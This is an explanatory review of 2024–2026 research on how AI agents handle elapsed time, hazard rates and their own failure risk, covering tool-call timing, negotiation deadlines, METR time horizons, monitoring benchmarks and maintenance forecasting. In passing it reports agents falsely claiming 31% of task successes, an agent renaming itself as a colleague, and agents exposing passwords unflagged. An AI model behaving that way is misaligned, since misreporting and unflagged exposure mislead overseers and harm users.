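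Cheng and colleagues measured how often 18 models agreed with people about whether to call a tool. They averaged each model's agreement rate on cases where people thought a call was needed with its rate on cases where they did not, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none reached 65% with timestamps on every message. Most models called tools more often when they saw timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a stand-in for time.

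In a further test, the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, for example "2 minutes passed", so that the models didn't have to subtract one timestamp from another. Most models did no better and the rest improved by at most 4 percentage points, which lack of information can't explain. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning suggests that they ignored time, since at most 16% of it contained any word about time and less than 4% contained a timestamp.

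TicToc could detect some wrong rules, such as checking a share price again after three minutes but not after three hours. But it can't distinguish a model that assumes a constant hazard of change from one that assumes a rising hazard, because information becomes less reliable with age under both assumptions. The answers it counts as correct are also people's preferences, which depend on both the chance of a change and how much trouble a tool call seems to be.

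A storage rule for web search offers a more exact standard. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts queries by how fast their answers change and gives each class a half-life. The chance that a saved page is out of date after time t is

1 − exp(−t ln 2 / half-life)

which is a constant hazard. With a half-life of three days, the chance is 50% after three days and 75% after six. For saved answers, which tend to go stale faster than pages, the system raises the rate by half, so the three-day figure becomes 65%.

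This rule would fail for a timetable that changes every Monday morning. A copy saved on Sunday night is out of date within hours, while one saved on Monday afternoon stays accurate for nearly a week. Researchers could adapt TicToc by telling the agent that the information changes at random times in some scenarios and on a fixed schedule in others. This would show whether the agent applies the same rule to both.

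### Noticing the date and keeping the old plan

Models sometimes ignore the time even when they clearly have it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user prepares for a dated event and comes back after it. In one, the user has a health check on 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand, and asks on 5 June how to spend the evening. The record doesn't show whether the check took place. The assistant has a clock tool, so it should at least avoid telling the user to fast.

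When the follow-up question left out the date, the five models checked the clock in 105 of 140 responses written after the event. The researchers could classify 92 of those 105 responses, and 42 of the 92 still treated the event as upcoming. Of the 32 classifiable responses written without checking the clock, 31 did the same, and 25 of those 31 came from one model that never checked the clock in these cases.

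The researchers also read the reasoning of the other four models in 346 responses where the current date was available. In 342 of them, the reasoning included a statement that the event's date had passed, but 116 of those 342 still gave advice as if the event were yet to happen. These models could do the date arithmetic, since they had scored at least 69 out of 70 on direct questions about dates.

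Giving the models more of the answer helped, as comparisons on matched responses show.

| What the researchers added | Event treated as upcoming, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date, in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A completed clock reading | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates, and whether the event had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The last addition removed the error in every model. It also does the final step of reasoning for them, much as telling people their 30-year flood risk spares them the calculation. And it had a side effect. About 54% of the responses that received it used words associated with a completed event, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended. (The count includes hedged mentions, so the true share of unfounded assumptions is lower.)

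Newer models can be much better at taking account of elapsed time. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the outdated plan in 20 of 24 responses, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. The samples are small and the conversations are artificial, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Su and colleagues' test can't detect a mistake about hazards, because a date is certain to pass. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) can't detect one either, because it tested fixed limits, such as saved data that expires after a stated time. A small model from 2024 chose the right action 37% of the time, whether or not the prompt gave the elapsed time. After training on examples with timestamps, it did so 99% of the time.

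Cheng and colleagues also found that training produced large gains, which carried over to scenarios left out of the training. Training therefore seems able to fix agents' tendency to ignore elapsed time. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend using ordinary code for simple expiry checks, which seems right.

Merimi and colleagues found models that applied a wrong rule to times, though again the rule was not about hazards. They gave models dated notices about disruptions that might affect an earlier choice, such as the restaurant booking. Two models, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B, abandoned every choice where the disruption would end before the activity began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of those choices. In a different set of 75 decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes when it received only the relevant notices. The models that failed were comparing intervals badly, and the notices made clear when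 each disruption would happen.

### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message took as much time as it would take to say aloud at ordinary speed, and the agents had no clock. When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest were told only the total time, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When they were shown the remaining time at every turn, they reached a deal 32% of the time. They were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the limit was on the number of turns instead.

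The countdown helped the agents, but a repeated reminder to act with urgency, containing no numbers, helped more. The agents seem to have had trouble both keeping count of the time and turning a number of seconds into a decision to settle.

In follow-up tests in May 2026, the agents were told to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36%, more than the countdown did, but GPT-5-mini fell from 16% to 14%. The countdown made a statistically reliable difference in only five of ten model configurations, partly because some models hardly ever reached a deal. No people took part, so it's unclear how well a person without a watch would do.

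With a fixed deadline, the chance of being cut off is zero until the last moment, and an agent should become more eager to settle as that moment approaches. If the negotiation could instead end at any moment, with the same chance each second, the agent should be no more eager after four minutes than at the start. Running both versions would show whether an agent understands the difference or just becomes more eager to settle as the conversation gets longer.

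### Questions that would reveal a wrong rule

The best existing design for this purpose is older and didn't involve agents. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the time elapsed so far and asked for the total, such as how long a man of a given age would live or how long a cake would be in the oven. They then picked a random moment within the predicted total, asked again with that as the elapsed time, and repeated this 12 times in each of 100 chains. If the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, its predictions settle into the distribution of durations it assumes before being told the elapsed time.

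For life spans, film lengths and baking times, the most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of pharaohs more accurately than people, who tend to guess too long. Any such distribution implies a hazard at every age, by the formula in the first section, so the method could show whether a model treats a hazard as rising. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye and did not calculate hazards. Their questions also drew on what GPT-4 had learned about familiar things, which differs from reasoning about a machine whose hazard someone has just described.

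A version with the three machines would avoid that problem. The model would read a description of each machine and estimate how long from today until that machine has a 50% chance of having failed.

| | New machine | After 100 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A: constant, known | 69 days | 69 days |
| Machine B: rising, shape 2 | 83 days | 30 days |
| Machine C: constant, unknown | 100 days | 200 days |

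After the same 100 days, one answer should be unchanged, another should fall by nearly two-thirds, and the last should double. A model that ignores elapsed time will give the same answers in both columns.

A model that wrongly thinks machine B's hazard is constant will also repeat its answer for B. To distinguish this mistake from ignoring elapsed time, a researcher could ask for the probability that the machine failed during an unobserved period. At a constant 1% a day, the answer is about 10% for ten days and 26% for 30. A model that gives those figures for machine B whatever the machine's age is taking account of time but wrongly assuming a constant hazard, while a model that gives the same figure for both periods is ignoring time.

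## How an agent's own risk of failure changes during a task

An agent planning a long task also has to estimate its own chance of making a mistake that ruins the work. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task. This is the same case as machine A, with steps in place of days. The chance of finishing n steps without an error is 0.99^n, which falls below half at step 69. For an even chance of finishing 1,000 steps, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.93% of the time.

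This calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky, that an error in one doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never recovers. If the agent noticed and repaired nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 would be fatal, and the point by which half of runs have failed would move from step 69 to step 693. If each unrepaired error made further errors more likely, the hazard would rise during the run. It is surprisingly hard to tell from records of agents' work which description is right.

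### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. It plots the agents' success rate against the time the tasks take people. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An agent may take far less than 27 hours to do a task of that length, so a hazard estimated from these curves is a risk of failure per hour of human work.

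The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard explains METR's earlier data well. If λ is the hazard per minute of human time, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−λt). Setting this equal to a success rate p gives the horizon for that rate:

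t(p) = −ln p / λ

Dividing one horizon by another cancels λ, so the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon for every agent. (Three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a 51% chance of all succeeding, so the 50% horizon should be roughly three times as long.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise.

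Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. It would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

People seemed to do better than they would under a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave 0.4%. Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles rather than squaring it.

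### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives their shape parameters as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. These values are all below 1, which implies a falling hazard, so an agent that gets through the first part of a task would be less likely to fail in the next.

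Ord changed position within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was persuaded by the Weibull curve's shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard fell during a task. The curve's fit was less informative, because its extra parameter meant it was bound to fit at least as well as a constant hazard. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but their shape parameter had hardly changed.

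The shape k greatly affects the chance of success at task lengths away from the 50% horizon t₅₀. At length t, that chance is 0.5 raised to the power (t/t₅₀)^k.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

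An agent whose hazard falls during a task does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant hazard would give it a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. A falling hazard with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 would give it a 99% horizon of less than a minute and a half.

It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve is the right one. METR's logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale fits slightly better, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's. Ord calls such horizons deeply uncertain, so a planner who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time can't rely on either curve's estimate.

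### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, rather than following a single task from beginning to end. A falling hazard could therefore arise in the same way as in the first section's mixed fleet of machines, with hard tasks corresponding to weak machines. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao proves that curves of this kind can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the hazard differs enough from task to task. When Zhao simulated such tasks, each with a true shape of 1, the fitted shape was 0.53. More generally, if tasks differ by a constant multiplier on the hazard, a fitted shape of 0.6 rules out only within-task shapes below 0.6, so the hazard within each task may be falling, constant or rising.

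Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The hazard rises during both kinds of task, with a shape parameter of 1.5. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour for the hard tasks and 16 hours for the easy ones.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 97% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 92% | 46% |
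| 8 hours | 0% | 78% | 39% |

If the last column is read as a survival curve, the hazard is about 29% an hour between one and two hours, and only 4% an hour between four and eight. Over the same range, the hazard doubles from 2% to 4% an hour on the easy tasks and also rises on the hard tasks. The overall curve flattens because the agent is already failing nearly all of the hard tasks by four hours. An agent that used this curve to judge its own chances would become less careful during a task while its risk was rising.

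Real tasks of equal length seem to differ a great deal. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. The average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### Two runs of the same task

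Running an agent on each task more than once helps distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent completes half of two-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard for it, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes some and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. In METR's data, according to an analysis Zhao cites, all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if tasks of a given length were equally hard. So tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty.

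Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k, the shape of the hazard within a task. Two runs of a one-hour task carry twice the cumulative hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), a single run of an equally hard two-hour task carries the same total, so its success rate should match the rate at which both one-hour runs succeed. If the hazard rises with k = 2, a task of only 85 minutes carries that total, and if it falls with k = 0.6, the task must last more than three hours. The required length is 2^(1/k) times the original, so Zhao can estimate k by comparing how success declines with task length for single runs and for pairs of runs.

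None of Zhao's main analyses showed a falling hazard within tasks. For the leading models, the typical estimated shape was about 2.6 in METR's older data and 1.9 in the newer data. A shape above 1 would mean a rising hazard, but the evidence for a rise is less secure than these estimates suggest. In the older data, all five leading models had shapes reliably above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the newer data, five models allowed this comparison, and three of them had shapes reliably above 1. When Zhao kept only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models had a shape reliably above 1.

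The method also makes a more basic assumption, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. If long tasks are harder from the start, success rates will drop steeply with length even when the hazard is constant within each task. A researcher who knows only whether each task succeeded usually can't tell whether this is the cause or whether the hazard rises during the task.

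Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous answer by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such problems eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task and in 72% when they were the first half of the longer one. For gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the biggest single cause.

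In every experiment, at least some problems also accumulated more hazard in the second half of the run than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Under a constant hazard, splitting the work would not have changed the error rate. The experiment shows that the constant-hazard assumption can fail, but it involved no tools and only one kind of problem, so it doesn't establish how badly the assumption fails on METR's tasks.

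### Following agents step by step

A more direct approach is to give every run the same maximum length and record the step at which it fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this for 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models. In a version of the marshmallow test, the agent could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end to get two.

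About one in six agents gave in, and 6% did so at the first step. After that, the average hazard was below 1% per step. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked once early and once late.

The curves for each model combine runs with very different instructions. An agent told to act as a child had more than eight times the odds of giving in at a given step as one told to act as an adult. The mix of instructions may therefore explain part of each curve's shape. Giving in is also a choice, unlike most failures in METR's tasks, which are mistakes.

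Mistakes can persist long after the step that caused them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Once it believed that it had asked Alex, failure was close to certain unless something made it check, even if it made no further mistakes.

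Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 74 runs, an agent kept a mistaken belief or plan and used it again later. In 68, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents retried, replanned or responded in some other way in 34, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the error recurred in another form.

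These figures can't give a general recovery rate, because runs in which the agent recovered would usually have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. A language model also did the labelling, and no human checked its consistency. Still, the third assumption behind the 99% calculation looks less pessimistic than it first seems, because although an error need not be fatal, even errors that somebody noticed usually went uncorrected in these runs.

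The original error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If errors were rare and equally likely at any step, the median would be about halfway. The hazard of a first mistake might fall with time, but the median might also be early because agents that get stuck have longer runs, which places the mistake at a smaller fraction of the run. How the hazard changes again depends on which event is counted. The risk of a first mistake may fall while the risk of a visible failure rises, because the consequences of a mistake take time to appear.

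Some agents stop working coherently. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown and detect it when an agent suddenly starts switching between tools much more haphazardly. Meltdowns occurred in up to 19% of runs and were most common in the strongest models, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. Their measure would miss an agent that repeats the same tool call forever, because that pattern is orderly.

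### Risk that grows with stored memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, so their risk can also grow over months of use as the notes accumulate and create more chances for mix-ups. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might store details of one diabetic patient's treatment and later include them in a reply to another diabetic patient.

An agent's violations can rise over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through an employee's mailbox from the energy company Enron, in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers paused the emails at intervals and tested the assistant on the same 40 requests each time. They counted only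 unsafe replies that came from stored material and did not occur when the assistant had no memory.

Violation rates generally rose as the agents' memory grew. In two simulated offices, systems that searched widely through old records reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that used only recent records stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. Shuffling past interactions didn't remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The researchers chose requests likely to cause violations, so these rates don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use.

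They also tested agents that can use a computer's files and passwords. Each agent had 20 programming jobs, with between zero and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes in its memory. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed passwords more often when their memory held more notes. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. No agent flagged what it was doing as unsafe.

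For someone running the agent, this is a hazard that rises with stored memory rather than age. The operator can reverse the rise, unlike wear in a bearing, by clearing the notes or having the agent search fewer of them. The rise happens across many separate tasks, so it is little evidence of how the hazard changes within a single run.

### What an agent should predict about itself

An agent has no single correct hazard to apply to itself, even if it understands all this. It should expect a lower chance of success on a longer task of the same kind, but how much lower depends on the shape. If the chance is 80% for one hour of human work, a constant hazard gives 64% for two hours and 41% for four. A shape of 0.6 gives 71% and 60%. An agent that gives 80% for all three lengths is ignoring cumulative risk, whichever shape is right.

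A forecast made partway through a task is a stricter test. Suppose the agent estimated a 64% chance of success on a two-hour task and has now done half of it.

| What the agent knows at the halfway point | Chance of finishing successfully |
|---|---|
| No fatal error so far, rising hazard (shape 2) | 72% |
| No fatal error so far, constant hazard | 80% |
| No fatal error so far, falling hazard (shape 0.6) | 86% |
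| Nothing about whether it has made a fatal error | 64% |

The last row may often be the realistic one. Reaching the halfway point should make an agent more confident only if a fatal error would have shown by then, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors usually went unnoticed or uncorrected. An agent that becomes more confident just because it is still working is treating the lack of a visible error as evidence that none has occurred.

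Zhao, Wang and colleagues, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues all judged agents' work without asking the agents how likely they were to succeed, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well agents know their own risk of failure. Agents that ignore evidence of their own errors, or expose passwords without mentioning it, probably lack some of the information they need to forecast well. But an agent could miss a particular error and still know, from its record on similar tasks, that it fails about a third of the time.

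Agents' comments about themselves are not a reliable substitute for a forecast. In the marshmallow experiment, agents blamed tiredness or boredom in about 20% of the cases where they gave in during the last six steps. Language models don't tire as people do, and Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are repeating the way people describe self-control. An agent's forecast of its own success could go wrong in the same way. It might fall late in a task because human workers tire, or rise because the task is nearly finished. Comparing forecasts with results at fixed points in tasks the agent has attempted several times would show whether the forecasts match its actual risk.

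## Agents tested on monitoring and maintenance tasks

A monitoring agent watches a system and responds when something happens. It usually can't cause the event, so it has to decide how often to check and when, if ever, to give up. Good decisions depend on how the chance of the event changes during the wait. Agents' behaviour in these tasks might therefore reveal what they assume about hazards.

### Waiting for an event that may never come

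*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 monitoring tasks in ten simulated web applications, including email, a calendar, a job site and a stock-trading site. A typical task is to watch the jobs page and apply for any new role that mentions a particular piece of software. Each task lasts up to ten minutes, during which a script generates events such as incoming emails and price changes.

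In 38 tasks the agent only has to report that an event has happened. In 42 it must also do something, such as open messages to look for an attachment. In the other 20 the event never happens. The agent reports by filling in a web form, which ends the task, so it passes a task without an event only if it doesn't fill in the form before time runs out.

The researchers tested three models with two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. One harness had a sleep tool, which lets the agent pause for a chosen number of seconds. The other had a waiting tool, which takes a condition in ordinary words, such as "a new email to arrive", and a maximum time. Every second, the waiting tool compares the page with its earlier state and prompts the model to judge whether any changes meet the condition.

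| Model and tool | All tasks completed | Tasks without an event completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, waiting tool | 75% | 95% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| GPT-5.4, sleep tool | 68% | 70% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| GPT-4o, waiting tool | 48% | 95% | $0.13 | 23 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep tool | 46% | 100% | $0.29 | 49 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, waiting tool | 48% | 95% | $0.01 | 60 s |
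| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep tool | 49% | 95% | $0.02 | 124 s |

Reaction time is the time from the event to the agent's report, measured only on successful tasks. An agent that never reports anything would pass every task without an event, so high scores on those tasks are weak evidence of good monitoring. GPT-4o passed all 20 of them with the sleep tool but failed nearly half of the tasks that required only a report.

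Maldaner and colleagues report that agents with the sleep tool paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or not at all. A ten-second pause delays the response by five seconds on average, so most of GPT-5.4's 42-second reaction time must have come from other things, such as reading pages and choosing actions.

The researchers then stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 completed 69% of them with the waiting tool, at a median cost of $0.48, and 56% with the sleep tool, at $4.65. One task with the sleep tool cost $31.15. Most failures with the sleep tool happened because the model stopped before the event occurred.

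### The hazard built into the tasks

For the ten-minute tasks, Maldaner and colleagues chose the time of each event at random, with every moment between 10 and 600 seconds equally likely. Someone who knew this, and knew that one task in five has no event, could work out the hazard. After t seconds, for t between 10 and 600, the probability that the event has not happened is

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (600 − t) / 590

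and the hazard is 0.8/590 divided by S(t). The chance that the event will still come is the second term of S(t) divided by the whole.

| Time without the event | Event will still come | Hazard per second | Event comes in the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.14% | 8% |
| 2 minutes | 76% | 0.16% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 67% | 0.22% | 13% |
| 8 minutes | 45% | 0.37% | 22% |
| 9 minutes | 29% | 0.48% | 29% |

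The chance that the event will ever happen falls while the chance that it will happen soon rises, as in the desk and bus problems.

These figures use only the timing, but an agent can also see the page. One task asks the agent to report when a code project has at least 2,000 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. Another asks for at least 100,000, and the count never gets that high during the task. An agent that looked at the current count could probably guess which of the two thresholds would be reached within ten minutes.

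The agents weren't told how the event times were chosen or asked for a probability, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they understand the hazard. They can also score well without understanding it, because giving up loses the task if the event is still to come and gains nothing if it isn't. An agent that keeps watching will therefore do as well as one that knows the hazard is rising, as in half of the shopping-mall experiment.

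The hazard keeps rising until the ten minutes are up, so each minute of watching offers a better chance than the one before. If the task was worth starting, the cost of watching is therefore not a reason to stop early.

That argument works only for an agent that knows about the ten-minute limit. After five minutes without the event, the chance that it will still come is 67% in the ordinary tasks but 78% in the 40-minute version, where the hazard at that point is only about a sixth as high. An agent cannot tell from the wait alone which version it is in. In everyday life the hazard may well fall over time, since a reply that hasn't come after a week may never come. So GPT-5.4 was not necessarily wrong about the hazard when it gave up early.

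GPT-5.4's final messages suggest a simpler explanation. In one task, the agent was supposed to report when a colleague mentioned the user in a chat. It ended the task by saying it had checked the chats and found no mention. That would be a good answer to a request to check once, so the agent may have lost track of the instruction to keep watching.

The logs might still contain evidence about hazards. An agent might shorten its pauses during the wait if it increasingly expected the event, or lengthen them if it was losing confidence that the event would happen. Maldaner and colleagues report the typical pause length but not how it changed during a task.

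The waiting tool's logs would be harder to interpret as evidence of the model's beliefs, because programmers set the tool's schedule. To catch changes on pages that don't update by themselves, the tool reloads the page after three minutes, again six minutes later, and then every eight minutes, unless the agent's time limit ends the wait first. The reloads therefore become less frequent while the hazard in these tasks rises, a schedule that would make more sense if the hazard were falling.

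Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the event times are artificial. They suggest that a future agent might learn how often each part of a page changes and divide its attention accordingly, but random timing would prevent this. Sampling times from real websites would make such learning possible and let researchers include hazards of different shapes.

### Server logs, software tests and training runs

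*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes agents that look for faults in a running application by reading its live logs, in 34 tasks from the DevOps-Gym benchmark. The asynchronous agents can run several lines of reasoning in parallel, and they averaged about two in these tasks. With both models tested, they were about as accurate as agents that work one step at a time, and they found the faults significantly sooner.

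One of the faults is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking up memory without releasing it. This is a software version of wear, because the risk of a crash rises as free memory runs out. The benchmark only required agents to detect the leak, not to estimate when the program was likely to crash or how much the risk would rise in the next hour.

Some operators give agents written advice about waiting. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes instructions from a harness that can run a task repeatedly at intervals the agent chooses. The instructions tell the agent to consider what it is waiting for, not just how long to sleep. In their example, a set of automated software tests takes about eight minutes, and an agent that wakes every 60 seconds will use its cache eight times before the tests finish. The cache is a stored record that saves the agent from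 processing the whole conversation again.

The instructions justify this by cost, but it also makes sense for a rising hazard. Tests that usually take eight minutes are unlikely to finish in the first three and quite likely to finish in the minute after the seventh. The example is less useful for an event with a constant hazard, such as a random hardware fault, because there is no expected time to sleep until. The instructions also mention long "quiet holds", but those are meant to keep the agent's messages easy for the user to read.

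Agents also monitor the training of new AI models, which can take days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its own agents do this and other research work. Citing that publication, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, compared with 46% of research tasks lasting several hours.

The 79% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often something was wrong with a run. If most runs were healthy, an agent could succeed at most checks by reporting that all was well. The figure also combines checks made in the first hour with checks made after days without trouble. There seems to be no public record of what agents do after long quiet periods on real servers, training runs or industrial plant, such as whether they check less often or become more confident that nothing will go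 wrong.

### Predicting how long a machine will last

In industrial maintenance, hazards often rise because parts wear out. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 maintenance scenarios involving equipment such as aircraft engines, bearings, gearboxes and lithium-ion batteries. In twenty of these, the agent must estimate remaining useful life, which is how long a part can keep working before it fails or falls below an agreed standard. This estimate is much more useful for machine B, which wears out, than for machine A, whose expected remaining life never changes.

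The agents could use 39 tools to load sensor data, run published forecasting methods and compare maintenance costs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.6%. Agents most often failed by using suitable tools in the wrong order. Newer models may do better.

Even with good tools, an agent has to choose between forecasts. Li and colleagues define a battery's end of life as the first cycle in which its capacity drops below 1.4 amp-hours. One tool predicts this by extending a straight line through past capacity readings. Its average error was about 7 cycles for two test batteries but 72 for a third, whose capacity sometimes recovered instead of falling steadily. The best tool's average error was between 11 and 16 cycles for each of the three. An agent that knows batteries wear out could still give a poor forecast by choosing a tool based on the wrong pattern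 of wear.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the battery tools with a system that searched reports and manuals and gave Opus 4.6 the most relevant passages. The model attempted each scenario three times. It succeeded on every attempt in all five remaining-life scenarios when it had the tools, but in only one of the five when it had the retrieved passages.

The test used only five scenarios, and the two methods' results differed in four of them. If the methods were equally likely to win each of those four, one or the other would win all four an eighth of the time. The pattern was the same when the researchers worded the requests more precisely, but those requests concerned the same five scenarios.

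The retrieval system's design also put it at a disadvantage. Under its instructions, the model could use only the retrieved passages and had to write "UNKNOWN" if a number it needed was missing. Remaining life is a forecast, so the reports may not have contained it. The result is good evidence that such forecasts require calculation, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood wear.

Opus 4.6 completed only 25% of scenarios when Li and colleagues removed all the specialised tools and had it write its own code. This test was much larger than the one with batteries. Li and colleagues warn that the reference answers for remaining life came from the same algorithms as the tools. An agent that used a different but reasonable method could therefore have been marked wrong.

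The agents were also poor judges of their own forecasts. The remaining-life scenarios normally require an agent to compare its predictions with known results and calculate the error. When Li and colleagues dropped this requirement, the apparent completion rate rose from 81% to 99.7%, but 31% of the claimed successes were false, with errors three to five times the permitted size. An agent looking after a working machine can't check its forecasts this way, because the machine hasn't failed yet.

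### Reading wear from a chart

Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, asked three of Google's Gemini models to estimate how many operating cycles a simulated aircraft engine had left. Each model saw a chart of the engine's sensor readings next to readings from similar engines that had run until they failed.

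The table compares the models with two other methods on two measures of error, both in cycles. One of these, root-mean-square error, gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained for this task | 14.5 | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | 22.5 |
| Same average answer for every engine | 42.0 | 36.1 |
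| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.1 | 32.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly extracted useful information from the charts, though it was less accurate than the specialised network. Flash-Lite was no better than the average answer on the first measure and only slightly better on the second. All three models did worse when the comparison engines were chosen at random instead of for their similarity.

The models were instructed to base their estimates only on the visible sensor readings and the comparison engines. A model could therefore do well by finding the engine with the most similar curve and reading off how long that engine had left, without accounting for how the hazard changes with age.

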